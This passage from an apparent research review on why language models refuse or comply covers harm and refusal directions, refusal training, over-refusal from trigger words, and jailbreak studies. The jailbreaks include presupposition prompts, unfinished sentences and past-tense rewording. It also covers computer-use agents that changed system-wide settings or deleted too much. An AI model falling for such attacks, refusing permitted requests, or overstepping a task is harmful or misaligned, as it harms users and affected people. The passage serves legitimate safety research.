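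Chua and colleagues describe Qwen-2.5-7B's signatures as similar to Llama's, but the persona and rewording attacks each left moderate to high levels of both signals in Qwen. Under the rewording attack, then, harm seems to register late in Llama, while in Qwen it seems to register without leading to refusal. Only the code attack registered as harmless in both models at the end of the request.

It is also unclear whether the signal during the answer reflects a judgment that the content is harmful or only a representation of its topic. Chua and colleagues computed the signal's direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, after erasing the refusal direction to get the model to write the harmful ones. A model has to keep track of what it is writing about, and a representation of explosives, for example, would also separate those two sets of answers. They also plotted each kind of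 attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a rise easier to find.

### Refusals that form but do not appear

One entry in the table fits none of the four accounts. The reworded requests activated Llama's refusal signal even though its harm signal was low, and the model answered them anyway. Something after the refusal signal must have stopped the model from refusing.

Zhong and Li (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They follow an earlier proposal that the model first detects harm, then gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and finally expresses the refusal in its late layers. When they added a direction for a compliant persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised the rate only to 2.6%, but adding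 it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%.

Their headline result is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%. But they had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The late layers therefore seem able to block a refusal that earlier layers have prepared. Without a refusal, however, the model complied on only 42% of the prompts. Most of its other replies were incoherent or gave only part of the harmful content.

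*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* similarly reports that when an attack attached a computer-generated string to the request, an early pattern of activity associated with refusal often persisted even when the attack suppressed the final refusal signal. Both failures come after the model has begun to refuse, so they can occur without the model misreading the request.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

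If models often answer because their refusal ignores their harm signal, linking the two should make them safer. Chua and colleagues tried this with a training method they call HARC. For each harmful training request, they measured how closely the state at the last request token pointed along the harmfulness direction ($p_{\text{harm}}$) and how closely the state at the template token pointed along the refusal direction ($p_{\text{ref}}$). Both numbers are cosine similarities. The training then penalised the model by

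$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a request has a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of −0.1, as a persona attack might produce. The first term is zero and the second is 0.6, so training raises the refusal signal but not the harm signal. For harmless requests, the penalty is the sum of the two signals' positive values, so training pushes both down to zero. Chua and colleagues applied the same penalties to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm signal appeared only there. They also trained the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalised changes in its responses to harmless ones.

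They then tested four kinds of attack, including rewording and code but not personas. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares these results with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. Its last column shows the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests in XSTest that each model refused.

| Model | Training | Attack success, average | Rewording | Code | Over-refusal |
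|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 74.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 15.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

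Ordinary training alone cut attack success by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7, and it worked about as well as HARC against reworded requests, so the 4.7-fold drop does not measure the effect of linking the two signals. The link had a clearer effect on over-refusal, which more than doubled with ordinary training but fell with HARC. A model that refuses because of a harm signal should be less likely to refuse a harmless request just because it contains an alarming word such as "kill".

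HARC helped least against code attacks. Chua and colleagues explain that it strengthens a harm signal the model already has, and the code attack left almost no signal to strengthen. If a model really did interpret an underspecified request as harmless, training of this kind would do little for the same reason. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, the success rate of code attacks fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the limit may depend on the model's size.

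### What the refusal decision draws on

A link between harm and refusal can be narrow. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on OLMo-3-7B, copying moral content between matched requests affected moral judgments more than refusals. In one pair, the user wants help either embezzling an employer's money or managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied progressively more dimensions of the moral content from one request to the other and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced.

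| Dimensions of moral content copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding moral content beyond three dimensions kept changing the model's judgment but not its refusal signal. Copying only the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying any amount of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a narrow representation of harm and makes little use of the model's other information about right and wrong.

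On this account, OLMo could fail to refuse a request that looks mild but would badly hurt someone, even if it judged the request to be wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because the estimated gap between judgment and refusal has a margin of error that includes zero. Also, since OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test, the experiment measured an internal refusal signal instead of actual refusals, which might behave differently.

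Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. At layer 12, copying the moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while copying only the harmfulness direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content more broadly. Erasing its refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's fell only from 75% to 73%. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive, and those for GPT-OSS-20B are only correlational. Reblitz-Richardson uses the other models to check whether the pattern is general, and bases the causal claim on OLMo alone.

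Llama-3.1-8B is also the model in which Chua and colleagues found that persona attacks suppress refusal without removing the harm signal. Evidently, a jailbreak can break the connection between moral content and refusal even when that connection is broad on ordinary requests. Models could therefore register harm and still not refuse for at least two reasons. In some models, refusal may use too little of the harm information the model registers, and in others, an attack may block that information's effect on refusal.

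### Doubts about the harmfulness direction

All of these results depend on the harmfulness direction tracking harm, which Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs and computed a harmfulness direction for each at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation in the harm signal.

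In those models, "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I bake a cake?" would get nearly the same harm score, because both end in a question mark. The cause is probably the set of requests that Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction, in which 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A difference of means would pick up that contrast too, since the state at the last token carries information about that token. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* raises the same general concern, that a direction can separate the examples it was computed from well because of superficial features of their wording.

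The objection does not rule out a harm signal. When Chang and colleagues removed the part that the last token explained, the remainder still agreed well between models from different pretraining runs (a correlation of 0.74 for most sets of pretraining data). The remainder might represent harm, but they did not test that. Punctuation is also unlikely to explain Zhao and colleagues' steering results, because steering along a direction that represented only a missing full stop should not make a model treat cakes as dangerous.

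In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) removed the final punctuation from every request before computing any directions. In 12 small models, the resulting direction gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The test included kinds of harmful requests not used to compute the direction, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The direction worked equally well in versions of the models from which others had removed the refusal direction, so the harm signal does not depend on the ability to refuse.

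This is only a partial reply, because Llorente-Saguer combined the states of all the tokens in a request instead of using the last one. The result shows that the states together contain information about harm, but not that the last token's state does. The signal is also less reliable for single requests than one might expect from the 98% figure. At a threshold that would flag 1% of harmless requests, it detected about 80% of harmful ones.

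A large angle between two directions can result from the choice of tokens used to compute them. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from all the tokens and another from the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did. The two were 73° apart, yet each could still separate harmful from harmless requests in the states used to compute the other. Zhao and colleagues report an angle of 84° between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 (a cosine similarity of about 0.1). That angle is therefore weaker evidence for two separate concepts, and the case for them has to rest on the question about cakes and bombs.

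The evidence for the refusal direction is stronger. The last token explained 19–57% of its variation in the models that Chang and colleagues checked. When they compared two models from different pretraining runs, the one with the stronger refusal signal on a jailbreak tended to refuse more often, even after the researchers removed the last token's influence. Changing the signal also changed behaviour by degrees. In one model, raising it from well below to well above its usual level reduced the share of jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse from 74% to 21%.

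### What is known about the order

For plain requests, the model's internal signal of harm appears at the end of the request, and its signal of refusal appears in the template that follows. This order is compatible with all four accounts, so it favours none. Premise 2 is about an earlier step, the choice of how to interpret the request, which none of these studies measured.

The harm signal may also begin before the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues examined only tokens near the end, and Llorente-Saguer's method combines all the tokens, so neither shows whether the signal first appears at a word like "bomb" or only once the request is complete. If it appeared at "shoot", before any mention of the parade, that would be evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.

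Some evidence suggests that a decision to refuse becomes harder to reverse than a decision to comply. Reblitz-Richardson found that at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, adding harmful content still raised the refusal signal, but removing it no longer lowered the signal. Such a model could still refuse if a harmful reading emerged only at a late layer, but it might also refuse if a harmless reading emerged equally late, which would be one route to over-refusal.

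Premise 3 remains untested because the requests in these studies either state the harm openly or disguise it on purpose. A test would need a request with a second, harmful reading that the model could reject. The persona attacks show that a model can answer unsafely without rejecting a harmful reading. The rewording attacks on Llama are compatible with premise 3, but a low harm signal could mean either that the model considered the harmful meaning and dropped it or that it never formed that meaning.

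### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

The missing experiment would follow the harm signal through matched requests, some ambiguous and some not. No published study appears to have done this. The parade request could have these versions:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Where should I stand to shoot the parade? |
| Camera | Where should I stand with my camera to shoot the parade? |
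| Gun | Where should I stand with my rifle to shoot the parade? |
| Camera, without "shoot" | Where should I stand to photograph the parade? |

All four versions end in the same words, so the last token cannot explain a difference between them. The researcher would measure the harm signal at every token from "shoot" or "photograph" through the first few dozen words of the answer, and the refusal signal at the template tokens. The test applies only if the model refuses the gun version.

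If the model commits to the camera reading, its harm signal for the ambiguous request should match the signal for the camera version throughout. If it recognizes the harmful reading late, the two signals should match only until the answer begins. If it registers the harm without acting on it, or weighs both readings, the signal for the ambiguous request should be higher before the answer begins, but refusals should rise with the signal only if the model weighs both.

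The harm signal has to be checked for each ambiguous request, because the average could be the same whether the model commits to one reading or keeps both open. Suppose the signal is 2.8 for camera requests and 7.8 for gun requests, and averages 4.8 over ten ambiguous ones. The model may have kept both readings open each time and produced a signal of 4.8 for every request. Or it may have committed to the camera reading in six cases and the gun reading in four, which gives the same average.

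Testing premise 2 also requires measuring which sense of "shoot" the model has settled on. A direction computed from the camera and gun versions above would mix sense with harm, because the gun version is also the harmful one. The researcher would also need harmless requests about guns, such as where to stand to shoot clay pigeons, and harmful requests about cameras, such as how to photograph a neighbour secretly through a window. The researcher could then compute separate directions for sense and harm, and test premise 2 directly by patching one sense into the other.

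Dual-use requests need different test prompts, since they have no second sense to patch in. Uppaal and colleagues' prompt sets, which vary only the stated intent, would be a natural starting point. If the harm signal for a request with no stated purpose matched the signal for the benign version, that would suggest that the model had assumed good intentions. The match might also mean that the harm direction detects only harmful wording, which is absent when a request's danger depends on who is asking.

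## Ordinary requests whose purpose is not stated

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree about dual-use requests once they know why someone is asking. GPT-4o wrote neutral questions and gave each one a harmless and a harmful motive. For instance, someone asking how to make a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

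Zheng and colleagues had 672 people label 280 questions as benign, malicious or ambiguous in light of each motive. They kept only the 45 questions whose labels at least five of six annotators agreed on. People often disagreed, then, even when they were given the asker's motive. Some of the disagreement may come from the motives themselves, because GPT-4o was told to write them without stating the intent explicitly.

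Nine models then answered the 45 questions. They often complied when the prompt gave a harmless motive and switched to some form of refusal when it gave a harmful one. Models can therefore take a stated purpose into account, but most users don't state one.

### One task with three intents

Uppaal and colleagues gave their 115 sets of benign, dual-use and malicious prompts to 20 models, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers for harm, and calculated two safety scores:

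$$\text{mean safety} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(b_i + d_i + m_i), \qquad \text{triplet safety} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\, d_i\, m_i$$

Here *N* is the number of sets, and $b_i$, $d_i$ and $m_i$ each equal 1 if the model's answer to the benign, dual-use or malicious prompt in set *i*, respectively, is safe, and 0 otherwise. Mean safety is the share of answers that are safe, and triplet safety is the share of sets in which all three answers are safe.

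Suppose 20% of a model's answers are unsafe. If each one falls in a different set of three, 60% of the sets contain an unsafe answer and triplet safety is 40%. If they are grouped so that all three answers in a set are unsafe, only 20% of the sets are affected and triplet safety is 80%. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, which Uppaal and colleagues take as a sign of more stable behaviour across intents.

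A model can behave stably without being sensitive to intent. A model that gave the same answer whatever the intent would usually pass or fail a whole set, which produces the highest triplet safety possible for a given mean.

Triplet safety was highest for requests for plans and procedures, and significantly lower for requests for explanations or troubleshooting. Uppaal and colleagues point out that an explanation can indirectly help someone do harm by revealing a mechanism or a weak point. Models may also react to visible signs of danger, since a request for step-by-step instructions looks riskier than a request for an explanation.

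### Answers that change with the wording

Uppaal and colleagues also compared each model's answers to five wordings of the same dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.2% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21.4%. The remaining 25.4% received a mix of safe and unsafe answers.

A model that assumes one type of user might change its answer if a new wording led it to assume a burglar instead of a homeowner. A model that weighs both possibilities would also change its answer if the wording moved its estimated probability of a burglar across the threshold for answering.

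Chance could produce mixtures too, because 15 of the 20 models ran with some randomness and could answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability *q* whatever the wording, the chance of a mixture in five attempts is

$$1 - q^5 - (1-q)^5$$

At *q* = 0.1, that is already 41%. The other five models ran without randomness, so their mixed results must come from the wording, but the average combines both groups. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each model the same prompt 40 times, which shows how much its answers vary when the wording stays fixed.

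### High-level answers and safer versions of the task

Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts into four kinds. Refusals were too rare for them to report an unsafe rate.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | About 2% | Not reported |
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
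| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

A high-level answer leaves out the steps but stays on the risky topic, so it can still reveal how something works or where it is vulnerable. If someone asks how to open a lock without the key, a general account of why cheap locks fail would help a burglar choose a target. A safer response might instead explain how to prove to a locksmith that you live in the house, which helps the owner and is of little use to a burglar.

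The table doesn't show that leaving out detail makes an answer more dangerous, because the models may have given high-level answers to the riskiest prompts. The unsafe rates are also probably too low. Four students graded a sample of answers from Llama-3.3-70B and rated the harm of its dual-use answers 0.71 points higher on average than Claude did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Users seem to prefer a similar kind of answer to a flat refusal. In a separate experiment with 480 people, Zheng and colleagues found that general information without usable details caused less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Developers who follow that preference would need to check what the general information reveals.

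The reframed answers also complicate the commitment hypothesis. A model could answer a safer version of the task because it noticed the risk or because it assumed the asker was the owner. In the second case, it would have committed to the harmless purpose and still given a safe answer. Assuming a harmless purpose leads to harm only when the answer would also help someone with bad intentions.

### Failing to detect a risk or failing to act on it

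When a model answered a dual-use prompt unsafely, Uppaal and colleagues then asked it how it should respond to that prompt. They counted a detection failure if the model recommended an unrestricted answer, and an execution failure if it recommended a constrained answer or a refusal.

Detection failures and execution failures were both common, but their balance varied widely between models, with detection failures making up the majority in some. Uppaal and colleagues link GPT-5.4's tendency towards execution failures to its safe-completion training, which teaches a model to limit its answers instead of simply refusing. The balance did not appear to correlate with the overall rate of unsafe answers, so two models with the same safety score might need different fixes.

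A detection failure could occur because the model settled on a harmless purpose, recognized the danger too late, or lacked knowledge of it. An execution failure could occur because the model recognized the harm but did not act on it, or judged that other considerations outweighed it. If the follow-up question works as intended, settling on a harmless purpose cannot explain most of GPT-5.4's unsafe answers, but it could explain many of those from other models.

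Besides the hint in the question itself, one reason for doubt is that Uppaal and colleagues asked it only about prompts that models had answered unsafely. A model that recommends a constrained answer to everything would seem to recognise every risk. This matters because some of Su and Cardie's models called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as they did ambiguous ones. Asking about the benign prompts in each set would show how often a model recommends limits where none are needed.

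Multiplying each answer type's share by its unsafe rate suggests that direct answers made up only about a third of the unsafe ones, while high-level answers made up about 37% and reframed answers about 30%. Many unsafe answers therefore seem to have included some restraint, though these figures are rough because they combine averages across models.

A model that recommends a constrained answer and then gives a high-level one has followed its own recommendation, even if the grader finds the result unsafe. The model detected the harm and limited its answer but left out too little, so this is not a case of unheeded harm. A direct answer followed by the same model's judgment that the request needed limits would be better evidence of unheeded harm, so the two analyses would be more informative together.

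### When a harmless request sounds dangerous

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake. A model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon may have interpreted the request as harmful, or it may be reacting to the words "blow up" regardless of their meaning.

A synonym can help distinguish the two, but not if it also removes the harmful reading, as "photograph" does in the parade request. If the request is actually harmful, a good synonym replaces the word but keeps the harmful meaning.

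In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmful requests that the models had refused and replaced the word most responsible for the refusal with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. For about a quarter of the prompts, no synonym could keep the meaning without sounding harmful. Language models rather than people checked that the other replacements preserved the meaning, so some may have softened the request slightly.

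Zhang and colleagues also inserted unrelated harm words into harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B often answered. Adding one of these words at the end raised the model's refusal rate by 33 percentage points, even though it could reliably identify the word that didn't belong in a separate chat.

In a test with harmless requests, however, 98.6% of the model's refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. This suggests that the model had committed to a harmful reading, though it could have formed that reading to justify a refusal already under way. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma, it similarly justified its refusal by explaining that yoga was dangerous.

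Zhang and colleagues tested 24 words that should make a request seem harmless, of types such as educational, professional and fictional, but no type reliably lowered refusal. Words like "poetic" and "whimsical" lowered it by about 30 points on harmless requests and 19 on harmful ones. "Whimsical" gives no reason for asking, so its effect is hard to explain as a change in the purpose the model assumed, although a whimsical answer might also be less useful to someone planning harm.

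### How training ties refusal to words

Kim and Kim produced this kind of sensitivity deliberately. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests, each answered with an explanation of the danger. For each version, they chose one keyword and added a stock apology only to the answers to requests containing it. They then measured how often the models complied with 50 harmless requests for each keyword.

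| Keyword in the harmless request | No stock apologies in training | Apologies tied to a different keyword | Apologies tied to this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

For each keyword, compliance was lowest when the apologies had accompanied it. Compliance for "money" fell to 42% whichever word the apologies accompanied, so that effect is less impressive than it looks. For "shoot", compliance stayed near 90% unless the apologies accompanied "shoot". The apologies taught the model nothing about what "shoot" means, so the extra refusals probably come from an association with the word.

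Other methods also link refusals to individual words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used three techniques to estimate which words led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, and the best one had 82% accuracy in matching the trigger words marked by annotators. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), the tokens associated with false refusals in Qwen and Gemma models included "sneak" and "ians", a word ending with no harmful meaning of its own.

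A model can refuse a request that contains no alarming words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful parts from requests in a safety training set. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". After training on the original requests and some ordinary ones, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these rewritten requests. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the originals, it still refused 45%.

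The model probably did not interpret a request that specifies legal access as a request about theft. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that resembled the training requests, including their harmless parts. The exact rates are weak evidence about commercial models, because this kind of training can produce very broad refusal. In one comparison, a model trained on the same harmful requests and a standard set of ordinary ones refused 96% of school maths problems.

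*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a reason refusal spreads this way. Throughout safety training, the model treated harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes as highly similar, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

If a model interpreted a harmless request as harmful, its internal state should resemble its state for a harmful request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B's internal states for tasks such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The states for wrongly refused requests were close to those for accepted requests for the same task, not to those for refused harmful requests. This may reflect the shared wording of the translation instructions more than how the model represents the content. Shared wording is a less likely explanation for Zhao and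 colleagues' earlier finding that, at the last token of a request, the states for refused harmless requests also resembled those for accepted harmless ones.

Surface features therefore explain most of these refusals better than commitment does, if those features include resemblance to training requests as well as individual words. Commitment could still explain some refusals of truly ambiguous requests, such as one about shooting the mayor at a wedding.

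### Discriminability and response bias

A model could refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or only because it refuses more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two changes. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

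The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.841) = 1. Discriminability, *d′*, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Response bias, *c*, measures the model's general tendency to refuse, and a lower value means it refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84.1% of unsafe requests and 15.9% of safe ones. The two *z* values are 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. The developer then tells it to be more careful, and the rates rise to 93.3% and 30.9%. The *z* values are now 1.5 and −0.5, so *d′* is still 2, but *c* has fallen to −0.5. The model refuses more unsafe requests only because it refuses more requests of both kinds. If it had refused 93.3% of unsafe requests and only 6.7% of safe ones, *d′* would have risen to 3.

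Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's message. The prompts differed in what they told the model to do, such as answer directly, refuse unsafe requests or ask about unclear intent, and in how precisely they explained it.

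All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering, with an average *c* of 0.30 against 0.55. If *d′* is 2.4, roughly the average in the study, this change raises the rate of correct refusals from about 74% to 82% and the rate of false refusals from about 4% to 7%. The type of prompt had a smaller effect on *d′*, and its direction varied between models. More precise instructions lowered *c* from 0.51 to 0.36 and had no reliable effect on *d′*.

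The results for the newest models are less certain because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models. They also counted clarifying questions as failures to refuse, which could lower *d′* for prompts that encourage such questions, even if asking was a sensible response to an unclear request.

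Dual-use requests limit how much discrimination can improve. If the homeowner and the burglar type the same words, the model refuses both equally often, so *H* equals *F* and *d′* is 0. A system prompt can change how often the model refuses them, and the threshold calculation gives the best rate, but no instruction can help the model tell them apart without more information.

### Agents that do harm nobody asked for

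An underspecified instruction can also lead to harm when the user's purpose is innocent. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, models that click, type and run commands on a computer. In one example, the user wanted to create a restricted account for remote access. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine instead of just that account, which allowed a weaker form of login for every account.

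The study began with 66 ordinary tasks. For each one, a language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur and slightly reworded the instruction to make them more likely. Other models checked that the new wording was realistic, had a safe interpretation and contained no request for the harm. The agent then carried out the instruction. If nothing harmful happened, the system revised the wording based on what the agent had done and tried again, up to ten times.

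This process produced 361 starting points, each combining a task, a possible harm and a reworded instruction. The table shows how many of those tested eventually led to harm, according to an automatic evaluator.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

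For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five attempts, so the rewording probably caused the harm. They tested Opus on a smaller sample without this filter, so its higher rates don't show that it is less safe. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked, which suggests the true rates are somewhat lower. For Haiku, about one in ten starting points led to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

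These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use, because the system kept searching for wordings that would lead to harm. Jones and colleagues also tried 117 confirmed examples on seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the examples led to harm at least once. For example, vague requests to clean up files led agents to delete too much.

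The user in these scenarios has an ordinary goal and does not want the harm. Jones and colleagues excluded cases where an attacker had hidden instructions or the agent had simply slipped, such as by clicking the wrong button. Where an agent wrote out its reasoning, they looked for signs that it had taken the harmful action deliberately, typically because it treated the action as necessary for the task.

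The agents therefore chose one reading of the request and acted on it, as premise 1 predicts. But premise 3 does not explain the harm, because it describes a model that overlooks danger in a reading it has rejected, and these agents carried out the dangerous reading. If they had judged whether the reading they chose was harmful, they should have noticed the problem. They may have judged only whether the user's goal was acceptable, or assumed that the user had authorised whatever the task seemed to need.

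The agent needed to choose the narrower action or ask before changing anything else. Refusing the whole task would also have been wrong, because each instruction had a safe interpretation. A check would have to cover what the agent was about to do, since a check for malicious users would have found none.

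## Jailbreak results that depend on what a prompt leaves out

Some jailbreaks succeed because of what they leave out, such as the user's purpose or the end of a sentence. The commitment hypothesis could explain them if the omission creates a harmless reading and the model settles on it. It cannot explain cases where the harmful meaning is still obvious, or where the model writes it out itself.

### Unstated social assumptions

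A remark can be prejudiced without containing an offensive word. If someone hears where a new neighbour comes from and says they will start locking the shed, the listener has to infer the insult. In linguistics, a presupposition is an assumption that a remark takes for granted, and an implicature is a meaning that it suggests without stating.

In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training teaches models to react to explicit signs of harm but neglects meanings that readers must infer. Their method has the model state the assumption behind a prejudiced remark and then continue from it. One version asks for the presupposition and the other for the implicature. In October 2026, they tested both versions on one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and three commercial ones: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows success rates averaged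 over the four models.

| Material | Direct prompt | Presupposition version | Implicature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes (225 scenarios) | 54% | 94% | 98% |
| Implied hate speech (249 posts) | 7% | 80% | 78% |
| Discriminatory code (250 requests) | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| All three | 23.3% | 77.7% | 66.8% |

The model cannot have simply missed the harmful reading, because it states the prejudice in its own words before it continues. Extra reasoning also did little to prevent the jailbreaks. When Chen and colleagues set Claude Opus 5.5 to its maximum reasoning effort, the presupposition version still succeeded 80% of the time on stereotypes, 82% on hate speech and 65% on code. If the model had only missed the harmful meaning, the extra reasoning should have helped more.

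The model could still have assumed a harmless purpose. Many of these requests are dual-use, since a teacher or a content moderator might want to know what a bigot believes. Weighing is also plausible, because a list of stereotypes does far less damage than instructions for a weapon. Unheeded harm would also explain the result, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from weighing.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the direct prompts and the method's prompts ask for different things. For hate speech, the direct prompt asks the model to write similar posts, whereas the method asks it to draw conclusions from someone else's view, and describing a prejudice is easier to justify than producing more of it. The judge model still counted a hateful statement when the answer attributed it to another person or criticised it, and a stereotype when the answer included a refusal.

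Three people checked whether the inferred assumptions in 100 cases were relevant, concerned the right group and led to distinct stereotypes, but they did not judge whether the answers were harmful. The code results are more convincing because the judge required a usable rule that treated people unfairly.

### Unfinished sentences

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, compared 210 openly harmful questions with versions of each that break off mid-sentence. Both versions contain the same harmful content, so the omission does not create a harmless reading. The experiment therefore tests when a refusal begins rather than how a model resolves ambiguity.

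The open models in the study often completed the sentence with harmful content and refused only afterwards. Kim and colleagues then told the models not to end the sentence, and the refusals came even later. They also found neurons whose activity rose at the ends of sentences. Doubling that activity made immediate refusals more common, but quadrupling it produced unrelated text.

The attack's success depended on how the unfinished part was worded. Phrases that introduce a method or a numbered procedure were among the most effective. Phrases that mark a hypothetical made the models safer than they were with the complete question. If the attack worked by offering a harmless reading, hypothetical phrasing should have helped, because it suggests that nobody intends to carry out the act.

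The model may refuse late because it detects the harm only after writing a sentence, or because it detects the harm immediately but cannot refuse until the sentence ends. Both would produce the same text, and Kim and colleagues recorded the refusals but not the internal harm signal, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The threshold for success was lenient. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a success, although the judge's instructions describe answers scoring up to 0.2 as safe. Stricter thresholds lower both success rates but leave a gap between them.

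| Score needed for success | Complete questions | Unfinished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| Above 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| Above 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

Human judges also rated more answers harmful when the prompt was an unfinished sentence instead of a complete question. For Llama-3.1-8B and one kind of unfinished sentence, they rated 47.1% of the answers harmful, compared with 24.8% for complete questions. The judge model's figures were 63.3% and 32.9%.

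A larger doubt is that the main results for Llama appear to come from prompts without a chat template, and leaving it out usually makes refusals rarer. With the template, Llama's rates were 16.7% for complete questions and 18.2% for unfinished ones, so the effect nearly disappeared. In Qwen3-4B, however, the template raised both rates, to 42.4% and 65.5%, so the attack does not depend on a missing template in every model. The attack had little effect on GPT-4o, whose average harm score was at most 0.041 for any type of unfinished sentence.

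### Questions about the past

A question about how people once did something dangerous could come from a historian or from someone planning to do it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They made 20 attempts at each request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives some of the results, as judged by GPT-4.

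| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
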